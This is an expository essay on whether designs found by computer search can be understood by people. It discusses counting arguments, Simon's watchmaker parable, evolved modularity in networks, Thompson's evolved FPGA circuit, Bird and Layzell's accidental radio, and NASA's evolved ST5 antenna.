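We can also do the count without deciding what looks tidy. Suppose a device has ten switches and a lamp. The switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, and engineers test all but 20 of them. The lamp could behave in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways on those 20 settings, and a device with any of these behaviours would pass all the tests. Suppose also that people can use a description of the lamp's behaviour on the untested settings only if it is at most ten symbols long, where each symbol is one of two. There are 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 such descriptions, and each can describe at most one behaviour. So fewer than 0.2% of the possible behaviours can have a usable description.

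This limit applies whatever language the descriptions are in. Learning new concepts would change which behaviours are easy to describe, but it would not increase their number unless people also learned to handle longer descriptions. Flint is therefore right that legible artefacts are rare, at least if legibility requires a short description.

Rarity alone does not make legible artefacts hard to find, though. Only about one in 10³⁰² of the lamp's possible behaviours passes the 1,004 tests, and a search can still find one because the score rewards each correct answer. Almost all the designs available to human designers are a mess too, and they find legible ones because they look for them. So the argument depends heavily on the premise that the objective ignores legibility.

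### Can the objective reward legibility?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, starts from a similar count and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. As Flint explains her argument, many models perform almost as well as the best one on any finite set of training data, so at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. The two claims are compatible because, in the toy language, a random search will probably miss the two tidy programs, but a programmer who wants one can look for it deliberately.

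Rudin's laboratory develops methods that search only among models people can read. One kind is a short list of rules, such as one that uses a person's age, sex and number of previous offences to predict whether they will be arrested within two years. Flint finds this persuasive, with the reservation that such models are legible because they are simple enough to understand at a glance. A 3D printer is too complex for that, but it can still come with a good manual. It is also much less clear that a short list of rules could recognise a cat.

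For larger models, someone would have to turn legibility into a score, and a search may raise that score without making the model more legible. Flint describes how Mike Wu and colleagues trained neural networks for medical diagnosis and rewarded them for giving outputs that a decision tree could imitate. A decision tree is a flow chart of simple questions that a doctor can follow. But the reward applied only to the outputs, so the network could still reach them in a completely different way. On one task, the tree and the network gave different outputs in 10% to 15% of cases, and the tree couldn't explain any of those cases.

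The counting argument also assumes that a search treats all successful candidates more or less alike, which real searches don't do. A search that tried the shortest programs in the toy language first would immediately find ++, which is as tidy as a program can be. Simplicity bias and modularity might lead real searches to favour legible artefacts even when nobody rewards legibility.

### Effects that nobody planned to use

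Search can also produce artefacts that work in ways nobody had thought of. An engineer designing a circuit uses the effects she knows about, such as how much current a transistor passes at a given voltage. She avoids stray effects, like the slight heating of one part by another, or doesn't know about them. A search that scores real circuits can use any effect that improves the score. If a little heat from one corner of the chip helps, the search will keep circuits that depend on it.

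Let *K* be the circuits that depend only on effects the engineer knows about, and let *E* be all the circuits she could make from the same materials. *E* contains everything in *K*, so the best score in *E* is at least as high as the best in *K*. If it is higher, the best circuit in *E* depends on something she doesn't know about. She may then have to discover a new fact about chips before she can explain her own circuit. People who later investigated a circuit that Adrian Thompson had evolved in the 1990s had this problem.

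This can also happen in searches run entirely in software. If most of the dogs in a collection of photographs are standing on grass, a network can improve its score by recognising grass. A program that plays a simulated game can score higher by exploiting a mistake in the simulator. But the scope for surprises depends on what can affect the score, and in a search through the 256 simplest cellular automata, every effect comes from a rule that anyone can read.

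Engineers can reduce the problem by testing candidates on several chips, at different temperatures, or with photographs from many places. An artefact that depends on one accidental feature will usually fail these tests. They protect less well against effects that nobody knows about, because nobody will have thought to vary them. Design doesn't rule out accidental effects either, since a bridge may owe some of its strength to friction in joints that the engineer left out of her calculations. But if her calculations were right, the bridge would stand without that friction, whereas a circuit produced by search may work only because of stray heat.

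### Impossible, unlikely or not guaranteed?

The argument from unplanned effects shows only that legibility isn't guaranteed, and Wolfram claimed no more than that in 2011. It doesn't show how often search will produce an artefact that nobody can explain, or how long it would take to find an explanation.

Irreducibility, where it exists, is a stronger barrier, because some predictions then take about as much work as the artefact itself does, however much people's concepts improve. It applies equally to designed artefacts. People may still be able to explain an irreducible artefact's mechanism or prove useful facts about it.

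If the premises of Flint's argument hold, search is unlikely to produce legible results, but how unlikely depends on the search. In the lamp example, a search that chose at random among the behaviours that pass the tests would find a describable one less than 0.2% of the time. If the search were instead about 500 times as likely to find each describable behaviour as each of the others, it would find a describable one about half the time.

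## Why might search produce understandable things anyway?

Natural selection favours organisms that survive and reproduce, whether or not they are easy to explain. Yet the parts inside an animal have recognisable jobs. Food passes through a tube and is processed by organs along it, and bones hold the body up while muscles pull on them through tendons. A reader of Flint's essay on search and design pointed out that this is surprising, because someone who knew only that animals consist of trillions of microscopic machines, and that a search had produced them, might expect to make no sense of their insides.

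Other readers thought this was overstated. People took a long time to work out what the brain was for, and doctors still choose many treatments because they seem to help, without knowing why. A mammal's insides also make more sense to us than a jellyfish's, perhaps because we are mammals. So animals are fairly legible at the scale of organs and much less so below it. They are still more legible than we would expect if evolution had picked a working animal at random from all the possible ones. The first reader thought this was because evolution goes through many rounds of small changes and tests.

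### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon had already explained why many rounds of change might produce things made of stable parts. He told a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. That makes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 jobs of ten steps each, and a phone call ruins only the job he is doing.

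Suppose the phone rings one time in 100 while either man is adding a part. Simon compared them using three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every one that Tempus completes.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five, a ratio of 20.
- Tempus gets through 1,000 parts without a call only 44 times in a million attempts, while Hora gets through ten parts about nine times in ten. Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly.

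Multiplying gives 20 × 20,000 ÷ 111, or about 3,600, which Simon rounded to 4,000. He repeated the figure in his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, and *Simon's Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* (Hapgood, 2016) quotes the passage.

An exact calculation gives about half as much. Let *p* be the chance of a call during a step, let *q* = 1 − *p*, and let *E*ₖ be the average number of steps needed to get *k* parts in place. To reach *k* parts, Tempus first has to reach *k* − 1, then take one more step, and with probability *p* he loses everything and starts again. So *E*ₖ = *E*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + *pE*ₖ, and working up from *E*₀ = 0 gives

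*E*ₙ = (*q*⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p*.

For Tempus, *n* is 1,000. For Hora, *n* is 10, and he does the job 111 times.

| Chance of a call per step | Tempus: steps per watch | Hora: steps per watch | Tempus ÷ Hora |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,720 | about 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | about 2,316,000 | about 1,174 | about 2,000 |

Simon's estimate is too high because he counted every attempt by Hora as taking about five steps. That is roughly right for attempts that a call ruins, but nine in ten attempts succeed and take all ten steps.

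The table also shows how much Hora's advantage depends on the interruptions. If the phone never rings, he is slightly slower than Tempus, because he has to join subassemblies as well as parts. If it rings once in 1,000 steps, he is only about one and a half times as fast as Tempus. The parable also assumes that a watch can be made of ten-part pieces and still keep time as well as Tempus's.

Simon was mainly interested in evolution, where the "phone calls" are whatever scatters a group of parts before it becomes stable. He called his assumptions "not particularly realistic" and didn't take the number seriously, though he thought it probably understated Hora's advantage. He concluded that a complex form evolves much faster if there are stable forms on the way to it, so the complex forms that have time to evolve are the ones built from subassemblies.

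In another of his examples, the saving is far greater. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying the 100¹⁰ combinations blindly would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. But if the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 10 × 50 = 500 attempts. The clicks help only because each dial's correct setting doesn't depend on the others. So the quick success of a step-by-step search is some evidence that the problem divides into parts.

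Such a division also makes a system easier to describe. Simon imagined a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. After a few hours, all the cubicles in a room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ. If the building has 50 rooms of 20 cubicles, 50 temperature readings then describe it about as well as 1,000 would. Simon called systems like this nearly decomposable. He also warned that people may fail to notice or understand complex systems that lack this structure, so it may be less common than the systems we know about suggest.

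The argument has a gap, though. Hora's subassemblies survive because they hold together, but a part can hold together without having a function that anyone could identify.

### Networks that fall into parts

Hora joins finished pieces, but many computer searches start with a complete network and change it a little at a time. For years these searches mostly produced tangled networks. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, solutions without clear modules are far more numerous than modular ones and usually score better. Even a search that starts from a modular solution soon moves away from it, because so many possible changes connect one module to another that at least one nearly always raises the score. Flint had only assumed that a search would drift like this, so the simulations are good evidence for his side.

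In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that they could keep evolved designs from becoming tangled by repeatedly changing the goal. They evolved circuits of logic gates in one experiment and small neural networks in another. The networks took as input a grid of eight pixels, four wide and two high, and certain patterns on each half counted as objects. When the goal was always to detect whether both sides had an object, the networks became tangled. Kashtan and Alon then kept switching between this goal and a related one, which was to detect whether at least one side had an object. The networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two results, and only the final part had to change when the goal did.

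A fixed goal can have the same effect if selection penalises connections. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) used the same eight-pixel task, with networks always having to detect whether there was an object on both sides. They ran 50 trials that selected networks only for correct answers and 50 that also favoured fewer and shorter connections. The penalty was weak, affecting selection only a quarter of the time.

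They measured modularity with a score called *Q*. A computer divides the network into groups, then takes the share of connections that lie inside the groups and subtracts the share that random wiring would put there. A network with no groups scores close to 0. For example, two triangles joined by a single link have seven connections, six of them inside a triangle. Random wiring would put about half inside, so *Q* is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36.

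After 25,000 generations, the typical *Q* was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The typical network with the cost answered correctly for all 256 possible patterns, while the typical one without it got about 2% wrong. The modular networks also adapted faster. When Clune and colleagues changed the question from "both sides" to "either side", networks evolved with the cost took a median of three generations to adapt, and the others took 65. For the opposite change, the medians were 12 and about 222.

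Some of these networks were legible in a fairly strong sense. In 39% of the trials with a connection cost, one node gave the right answer for the left side and another gave it for the right, so an investigator could have said what each node was for. This never happened without the cost. In the other 61% of trials with a connection cost, nobody could have explained the network so neatly.

Clune and colleagues also mapped the best network they could find for each combination of connection cost and modularity. Some non-modular networks answered perfectly too, so selecting only for correct answers did not steer the search away from them. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also produces modules inside larger modules, as in Hora's watches.

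The result seems especially relevant to physical devices, where connections always use up resources. A body has to carry food, blood and force from place to place, so it helps to keep the cells that digest food together and near the food. Engineers likewise have to find room on a chip for every wire. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) describes a study of on-chip communication networks in which giving more weight to cost again produced more modular designs. In software, a node can usually connect to every node in the next layer without lowering the score. Search may therefore produce more legible hardware than software, if the objective penalises wiring.

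### How reliable are these results?

Changing goals has not reliably produced modular networks. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only when the goals change at certain rates, and that some kinds of network don't show it at all. In 2022, researchers tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's neural network experiment and got tangled networks whether or not the goal changed. They had simplified the method of choosing parents, so the repetition wasn't exact, but if the effect explains modularity throughout nature, it shouldn't depend on such details. They suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals selects networks tuned to that one switch. Networks that never faced the same goal twice might have more use for general-purpose modules.

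Evidence from bacteria is also disputed. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* compared 117 species and found that those from more variable habitats had more modular networks of chemical reactions, as Kashtan and Alon's theory predicts. Takemoto (2013) repeated the analysis with newer data in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* and could not confirm the pattern. He concluded that it probably came from gaps in what biologists knew about the reactions.

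Another theory is that modules appear when one network has to do several partly different jobs. In the model behind *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, networks of genes that switch each other on and off are selected first for producing one pattern of activity, and later for producing a second as well. The second pattern matches the first in some genes and differs in others. Links between these two groups of genes make it harder to produce both patterns, so modular networks do better. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that the effect was greater in networks with fewer links. But *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, which simulated hosts and parasites evolving against each other, found no increase in modularity at any setting.

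Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, tried the two-pattern task with ten genes and a standard search program. The program always kept its ten best networks and chose parents through small contests. Modularity fell when they added the second pattern. It rose when they made the search favour high scorers less strongly, by no longer protecting the ten best and by choosing parents in proportion to their scores. Modularity also depended on how the program combined two parents. The average *Q* was 0.34 when it exchanged links in a way that kept modules whole, and 0.20 when it didn't combine parents.

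Qin and colleagues took high-scoring tangled networks and deleted every link between the two groups of genes. The simplified networks often scored even higher. The search had missed solutions that were both better and tidier, and the researchers could not fully explain why. This result counts against relying on search alone to produce modules, but it is encouraging for engineers, who may be able to tidy up an artefact found by search without making it worse.

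### Simple outputs are more likely

Search can also favour simple outputs, even if nothing rewards simplicity. This is called simplicity bias, and it is separate from modularity, which concerns how an artefact's parts are connected. Someone typing digits at random has a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing the first 1,000 digits of π. If they instead type a random computer program on a keyboard with 100 keys, and a program of 100 characters can print those digits, the chance of typing that program is one in 100¹⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰. That is still negligible, but it is 10⁸⁰⁰ times as likely. Typing programs would not give the same advantage for a list of 1,000 digits with no pattern, because no short program prints it.

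Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued in 2018 that something similar happens in many processes that turn an input into an output, such as the folding of a genetic sequence into a molecule. They gave an upper limit on the probability *P*(*x*) that a random input produces the output *x*:

*P*(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*x*) − *b*)

Here *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest description of *x*, which they estimated by compressing *x*, while *a* and *b* depend on the process but not on the output. The limit falls exponentially as *K*(*x*) grows, so if *a* is 1, each extra binary digit in the shortest description halves the limit.

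If a process has a short description, so do its likely outputs. When a process produces some output one time in eight, at most eight outputs can be that common, so three binary digits are enough to identify it to anyone who has a description of the process. An output with no short description must therefore be rare. A simple output may also be rare, because this argument sets only an upper limit on how likely an output can be.

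The bias can greatly change how often a search finds something legible. For the lamp with 20 untested settings, a search equally likely to find any of the 1,048,576 possible behaviours would find one with a usable description (at most ten symbols) less than 0.2% of the time. Now suppose that two behaviours have a shortest description of one symbol, four of two symbols, eight of three, and so on up to 19 symbols, which covers all but two of the behaviours. Suppose also that each behaviour is as likely, relative to the others, as the formula allows.

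| Value of *a* | Chance of finding a describable behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (no bias) | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 99.9% |

When *a* is 1, each extra symbol doubles the number of behaviours but halves the chance of each, so all 19 lengths are equally likely, and ten of them are short enough to use. With a weaker bias, the search mostly finds behaviours that nobody can describe. The bias towards individual simple outputs therefore has to be strong enough to make up for how few of them there are, and showing only that it exists is not enough.

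Iain Johnston, Louis and colleagues applied the idea to biology in 2022. They argued that random mutations produce simple and symmetrical forms far more often than complicated ones, so natural selection has more of them to act on, even if symmetry has no advantage. They found the expected preference for simple forms in clusters of proteins, in the shapes of RNA molecules and in a model of gene regulation. This might partly explain why living things look more orderly than a count of the possible forms would suggest. It can't be the only explanation, because symmetry is often useful too.

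Chris Mingard, Louis and colleagues reported in 2025 that neural networks have a similar bias. They studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 2⁷ = 128 combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, each assigning an answer to every combination. Networks with randomly chosen weights were so much more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one that this made up for the far greater number of complex functions. When the researchers set up the networks to weaken this bias, the trained networks did worse on new inputs.

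Training doesn't pick a network at random, but Louis's group argues that the bias in random networks largely carries over to trained ones, because training reaches a function more easily when many settings of the network compute it. That is plausible for small networks, but much harder to check in a network with billions of parameters.

### A simple function can have a messy mechanism

Even a strong simplicity bias would mainly help people predict what an artefact does, because the bias applies to the function and not to the mechanism that computes it. In the toy language, each instruction adds or subtracts one. Of the 1,024 programs of ten instructions, only one adds ten to a number, and it is tidy. Another 252 leave the number unchanged, but only two of those are tidy. A random search is therefore 252 times as likely to find a program that leaves the number unchanged as one that adds ten,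 and the program it finds will almost certainly be untidy. The function is likely because many mechanisms compute it, and most of those mechanisms are untidy.

The same may well be true of neural networks. If a simple function is common among random networks because a huge number of settings compute it, the bias towards simple functions gives us no reason to expect a setting whose parts anyone could explain. A connection cost is more useful here because it acts directly on the mechanism.

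A function can also have a short description that doesn't suit human minds. For instance, the lamp might light whenever the square of the setting's number leaves a remainder of two when divided by seven. Someone flicking the switches would be unlikely to guess that rule. This is less of a problem in the experiments than in theory, because the researchers estimated simplicity by compression, which mostly detects repetition, and people are good at seeing repetition. A function that counts as simple by this measure will often look simple to us too, though someone still has to find the description.

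Modularity doesn't make a mechanism legible either. When a reader said they expected trained networks to be fairly modular, Flint agreed that they might be, but said that people also need a story about what each module does. Sometimes the modules don't even have separate jobs. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* found that moderately modular wiring does not show that a network's parts do different things. Modules may specialise only when there are extremely few connections between them.

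How modular a neural network's wiring appears depends on how researchers measure it. One group reported that trained image-recognition networks were more modular than chance would explain, but the difference disappeared when they used another measure.

### Rewarding legibility directly

Engineers who want legible artefacts can make structure part of the objective instead of relying on these biases. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) did this with evolved neural networks, partly to improve performance by matching the network's structure to the problem's. Researchers have also trained language models with most of their connection weights forced to zero, to make their workings easier to understand.

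Requiring a search to produce structure can improve performance. Clune and colleagues accept that the best possible tangled network usually outperforms the best possible modular one, yet in their experiment the networks penalised for their connections did better. The explanation is that a search rarely finds the best possible network, and it has an easier job when there are fewer connections to adjust and each change affects only one module.

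Search is most likely to produce understandable things when the problem divides into parts. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that modularity is critical to how efficiently people learn, and links this to the No Free Lunch Theorem, which shows that no method of learning or search beats the others on average across all possible problems. A preference for modules therefore helps only if real problems tend to suit it. Clune and colleagues also tried a problem that doesn't divide, deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The connection cost still made the networks more modular, though less so than on the divisible task. On a problem like that, the modules may not do jobs that an engineer would recognise as separate.

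Connections are easy to count, but an engineer who wants to reward legibility itself has to judge explanations. One reader suggested to Flint that any method of inspecting a finished network could become part of its training. An engineer could then search for pairs of an artefact and an explanation of how it works, and reward the pairs whose explanations convinced a judge. Flint objected that such a search provides no way to check whether an explanation is true.

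Even a careful judge can't fully solve this. Suppose a search produces 10,000 pairs, 100 of which have accurate accounts, and the judge approves 95% of the accurate accounts and 5% of the inaccurate ones. She will approve 95 accurate accounts and 495 inaccurate ones, so about 84% of the accounts she approves will be wrong. A search that keeps refining the approved pairs could make this worse, because it will favour the kinds of mistake she overlooks. People also judge their own understanding poorly, as the experiments with zips and can openers showed, so feeling that an account makes sense is weak evidence that it does.

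Flint's preferred solution was to automate design itself. A computer would build an artefact piece by piece and develop the account alongside it, reorganising the artefact whenever a simpler account became possible. He proposed this as a direction for research and did not offer a working method. Even with such a method, somebody would still need to check that the account was true.

An engineer can test the account by using it to predict the effects of damage. Suppose that, according to the account, a certain node in the eight-pixel network encodes whether there is an object on the left. The engineer can fix that node at its "no object" value. If the account is right, the network, which detects whether there are objects on both sides, will now fail on every pattern that has both and still be correct on all the others. An account that merely sounded convincing would be unlikely to predict this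 so exactly. Rewarding accounts for passing such tests is safer than rewarding them for convincing a judge, as long as the search has no advance information about which nodes the engineer will change.

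## What do engineers learn when they take computer-found devices apart?

Engineers have tested real devices by holding one part fixed at a time and seeing what stops working. The best-known case is a circuit that Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved on a chip in the mid-1990s. An analysis published three years later explained most of the circuit's strange behaviour, though people mention the analysis less often than the behaviour.

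### A circuit without a clock

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can reset. He used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 cells. Each cell exchanged signals only with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 binary digits, 18 per cell, specified the circuit, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible strings.

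The circuit had to tell two tones apart. Its input was a voltage that went up and down either 1,000 or 10,000 times a second, and its output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock signal, or with a capacitor that charges through a resistor, but Thompson supplied neither. A cell passes on a signal within about five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

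The computer started with 50 random circuits and loaded each onto the real chip. It fed in five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order, and measured the output. Apart from some small corrections, the score was proportional to

|average output for 1 kHz − average output for 10 kHz|.

The best circuit went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by combining the strings of high-scoring circuits and flipping two or three digits in each. Earlier experiments had scored circuits only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements, and those searches failed.

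The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. At generation 2,550, the output was a waveform that, in Thompson's view, a digital designer would find utterly absurd. The output looked right by generation 3,500, the last stray spikes disappeared at around 4,100, and he stopped at 5,000. That required about 250,000 five-second tests, or two weeks of testing. The whole experiment took two to three weeks and used none of his time, because he was working on another project.

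Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. Only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. A program picked cells at random, held each one at a constant 0 or 1, and left it that way if the circuit's score didn't fall. Holding certain cells constant did damage too slight for the program to detect until it had done this to several of them, so Thompson also had to watch an oscilloscope. The final circuit needed only 32 cells.

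Some of the cells that Thompson couldn't hold constant had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers had intended the cells for digital logic, which treats every voltage as 0 or 1, but each cell is a group of transistors with a continuous range of behaviour. Digital designers follow rules, such as waiting for a clock, that let them ignore this range, but the search had no such rules.

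The circuit worked across the roughly 10 °C range, centred on 31 °C, that the chip had experienced during the search. When a 60-watt light bulb heated the chip to 43 °C, the output for the faster tone began to drop out briefly. When Thompson opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip cooled to 23.5 °C, the slower tone caused similar problems. He also moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. But another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type. It depended on the particular silicon it evolved on, though less than some retellings suggest.

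### What the analysis explained

In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an attempt to explain the circuit, which they thought was probably the strangest anyone had evolved. They warned that an evolved circuit may not divide into parts with separate functions, so they asked narrower questions than "how does it work?". Their main question was whether the circuit would keep working. Tests during a search have to be short, so a circuit could pass them all and then suddenly change its behaviour much later.

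The engineers first drew the circuit as if its cells were ordinary logic gates. This couldn't be entirely right, because the circuit contained feedback loops that digital designers avoid. But the drawing showed three connected groups of cells, which they labelled A, B and C. Whenever the input is high, the gates break every loop in A and B. An AND gate can do this because if one of its inputs is 0, its output is 0 regardless of the other input, so a signal can't keep going round. All the cells in A and B settle within 20 nanoseconds and don't change again until the input goes low. Part C is a loop that holds the output steady.

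Thompson and Layzell then tried single pulses as long as the high half of a cycle, which is 500 microseconds for the slower tone and 50 for the faster one. The output went high after a short pulse and low after a long one, within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. So the circuit was measuring how long each pulse lasted, even though the search had never tested it on single pulses. Yet nothing in the circuit appeared to be keeping time. Every cell seemed to be static for almost the whole pulse, and the longer pulse lasts 25,000 times as long as A and B take to settle.

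They found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. When they connected internal signals to outside pins, one at a time, the circuit sometimes stopped working, but when it did work they saw no activity. They also designed a detector for pulses too brief to observe directly, and it caught none. In a simulation they varied the delays and stray capacitances, but the simulated circuit never distinguished the two pulses, and neither did a copy they built from separate chips.

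The records of the search were more helpful. Thompson and Layzell went back to the first circuit that had responded to the input's frequency at all. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. The circuit just before it in the search always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should have made no difference, such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

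Part A of the final circuit had similar oscillations. When a pulse ended, A began to oscillate in a way that depended on the pulse's length, and B and C turned the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood how B and C did this well enough to simulate it. They could also explain the unconnected cells, which all lay on or beside the paths from A to B and C. Interfering with these cells had a similar effect to changing the delays along those paths.

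They couldn't explain how part A retained the length of a pulse while all its cells were static. They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged, and they ruled out several alternatives, including the chip heating itself. They were more confident that the circuit was reliable, because every high half-cycle returns all the cells to the same logic state, so a fault has little chance to build up. This is a good argument but not a complete proof, because the unidentified effect isn't part of that logic state.

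By the four grades of legibility, people could predict what the circuit would do on its own chip at ordinary temperatures and explain all but one step of its mechanism. They could not modify it safely, because even the choice of an unused input could affect its behaviour. The search took a few weeks of computer time, while the explanation required two specialists who designed their own instruments.

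### Oscillators and an accidental radio

Layzell also built a board of electronic switches that let a computer connect ordinary components in any combination. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes how Bird and Layzell searched in 2002 for an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a fixed frequency. The target was 25,000 cycles a second, using ten transistors and no capacitors. Ten of the 20 searches got within 1% of the target.

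They never established how those ten oscillators worked. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30%, so small differences between supposedly identical parts mattered. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected didn't oscillate. They suspected the switches on the board were involved, but could measure only the voltages at a switch's terminals, not what happened inside it.

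Some of the other searches produced odder circuits, which scored well without oscillating properly. Oscillation hardly ever arises by chance in a random network of transistors, so to get the search started, the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. The odd circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough to score well during the two-thousandths of a second that each measurement lasted. A metal track on the circuit board, attached to an open switch, was acting as an aerial. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody put a hand close by.

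Bird and Layzell could explain their failures better than their successes. Once someone suspects that a circuit is acting as a radio, it is easy to check, because engineers know what an aerial does. The working oscillators relied on effects too small and too numerous to match any familiar device.

Layzell had seen other circuits depend on equipment in the laboratory. One stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was observing it with, because current had been flowing to earth through the instrument. He confirmed this by simulating the circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They would work without the iron only if the computer set their switches again in the original order. Bird and Layzell thought that some initial electrical charge was responsible,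 but did not identify it.

Bird and Layzell pointed out that nobody could have found the evolved radio in a simulation, because whoever writes a simulation has to decide beforehand which signals exist. They accepted that tighter restrictions would make evolved circuits easier to understand, but thought engineers would lose such discoveries. Giving up some legibility to keep them seems more worthwhile for someone who wants new kinds of sensor than for someone who wants an oscillator.

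These circuits were probably not typical, since researchers have more reason to write about the strange ones. Jason Lohn, who led work on evolved antennas at NASA, noted in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that a number of evolutionary programs had produced designs that other inventors had already patented. Engineers already have an explanation for such a design, even though the computer didn't use it.

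### The antenna that NASA flew

Lohn's own project produced an antenna that had to work outside a laboratory, on NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. The mission's three satellites were each about half a metre across and weighed 25 kilograms, and they needed small antennas to communicate with the ground. Linden, Hornby and colleagues set out the requirements. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres wide and high, and send a strong enough signal over a wide range of angles at two frequencies.

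The computer built each candidate antenna from a list of instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle", and then simulated how well it would transmit and receive. At first the engineers allowed only antennas with four identical arms, so the computer evolved one arm and made three copies, each rotated a further 90 degrees.

According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, NASA then moved the satellites to a much lower orbit, when the first evolved antennas were already going through flight-qualification tests. In the new orbit, the antennas would also have to send a signal almost straight up. The engineers knew that an antenna with four symmetrical arms can't do this, because the arms' signals cancel in that direction, so they limited the search to antennas with a single arm. They also ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to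 make precisely enough. They had a new antenna in less than a month.

People used their general understanding of antennas to change the search space and how designs were scored, and the computer searched again. Nobody worked out which bends in the old wire to change, which is how engineers usually think of modifying an artefact. Lohn told SpaceNews that one advantage of the software was that it could quickly adapt designs to new requirements. His claim is reasonable, as long as somebody still knows enough to see that four arms won't meet them.

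The mission's managers had originally hired a contractor, whose engineers designed a conventional antenna of four wires wound into a helix. Each satellite carried two antennas, so Linden and colleagues compared pairs on a model of the satellite:

| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| two conventional | 38% |
| one conventional, one evolved | 80% |
| two evolved | 93% |

The evolved antenna also took about three person-months to design and make, against five for the conventional one. But we can't tell from the comparison how much better the antenna that flew was, because the accompanying measurements are for a different evolved antenna, and the people who made the comparison had also evolved the winner. In a prize entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden described two of their early antennas as "comparable in performance" to the contractor's. In the same entry, they wrote that the contractor's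 antenna didn't meet the mission's requirements and that the evolved one did. Both can be true, since an antenna can be good in general and still miss a particular requirement, but "comparable" is a weaker claim than 93% against 38%.

Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center measured the antenna in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, and confirmed that it met the requirements. NASA didn't need an explanation for every bend in the wire. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, and Linden and colleagues describe their antenna as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

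Measurement was a good substitute for a rationale here because an antenna does so little. During the search, the computer calculated the signal strength in steps of five degrees, or about 1,300 directions at each of the two frequencies. A small antenna's signal changes gradually with direction, so it is unlikely to do anything unexpected between those points. A neural network that sorts numbers is far harder to test, because sorting one list correctly is little evidence that it will sort others correctly.

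The engineers called the antenna's shape organic-looking and doubted that an expert would have come up with it. But it relies on no unknown effects, because the computer scored every candidate with the known equations of electromagnetism. When the same group evolved an antenna for another NASA satellite, laboratory measurements agreed well with the simulation. By contrast, nobody could make a simulation of Thompson's circuit agree with the chip, even after years of trying.

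### Pictures made of metal

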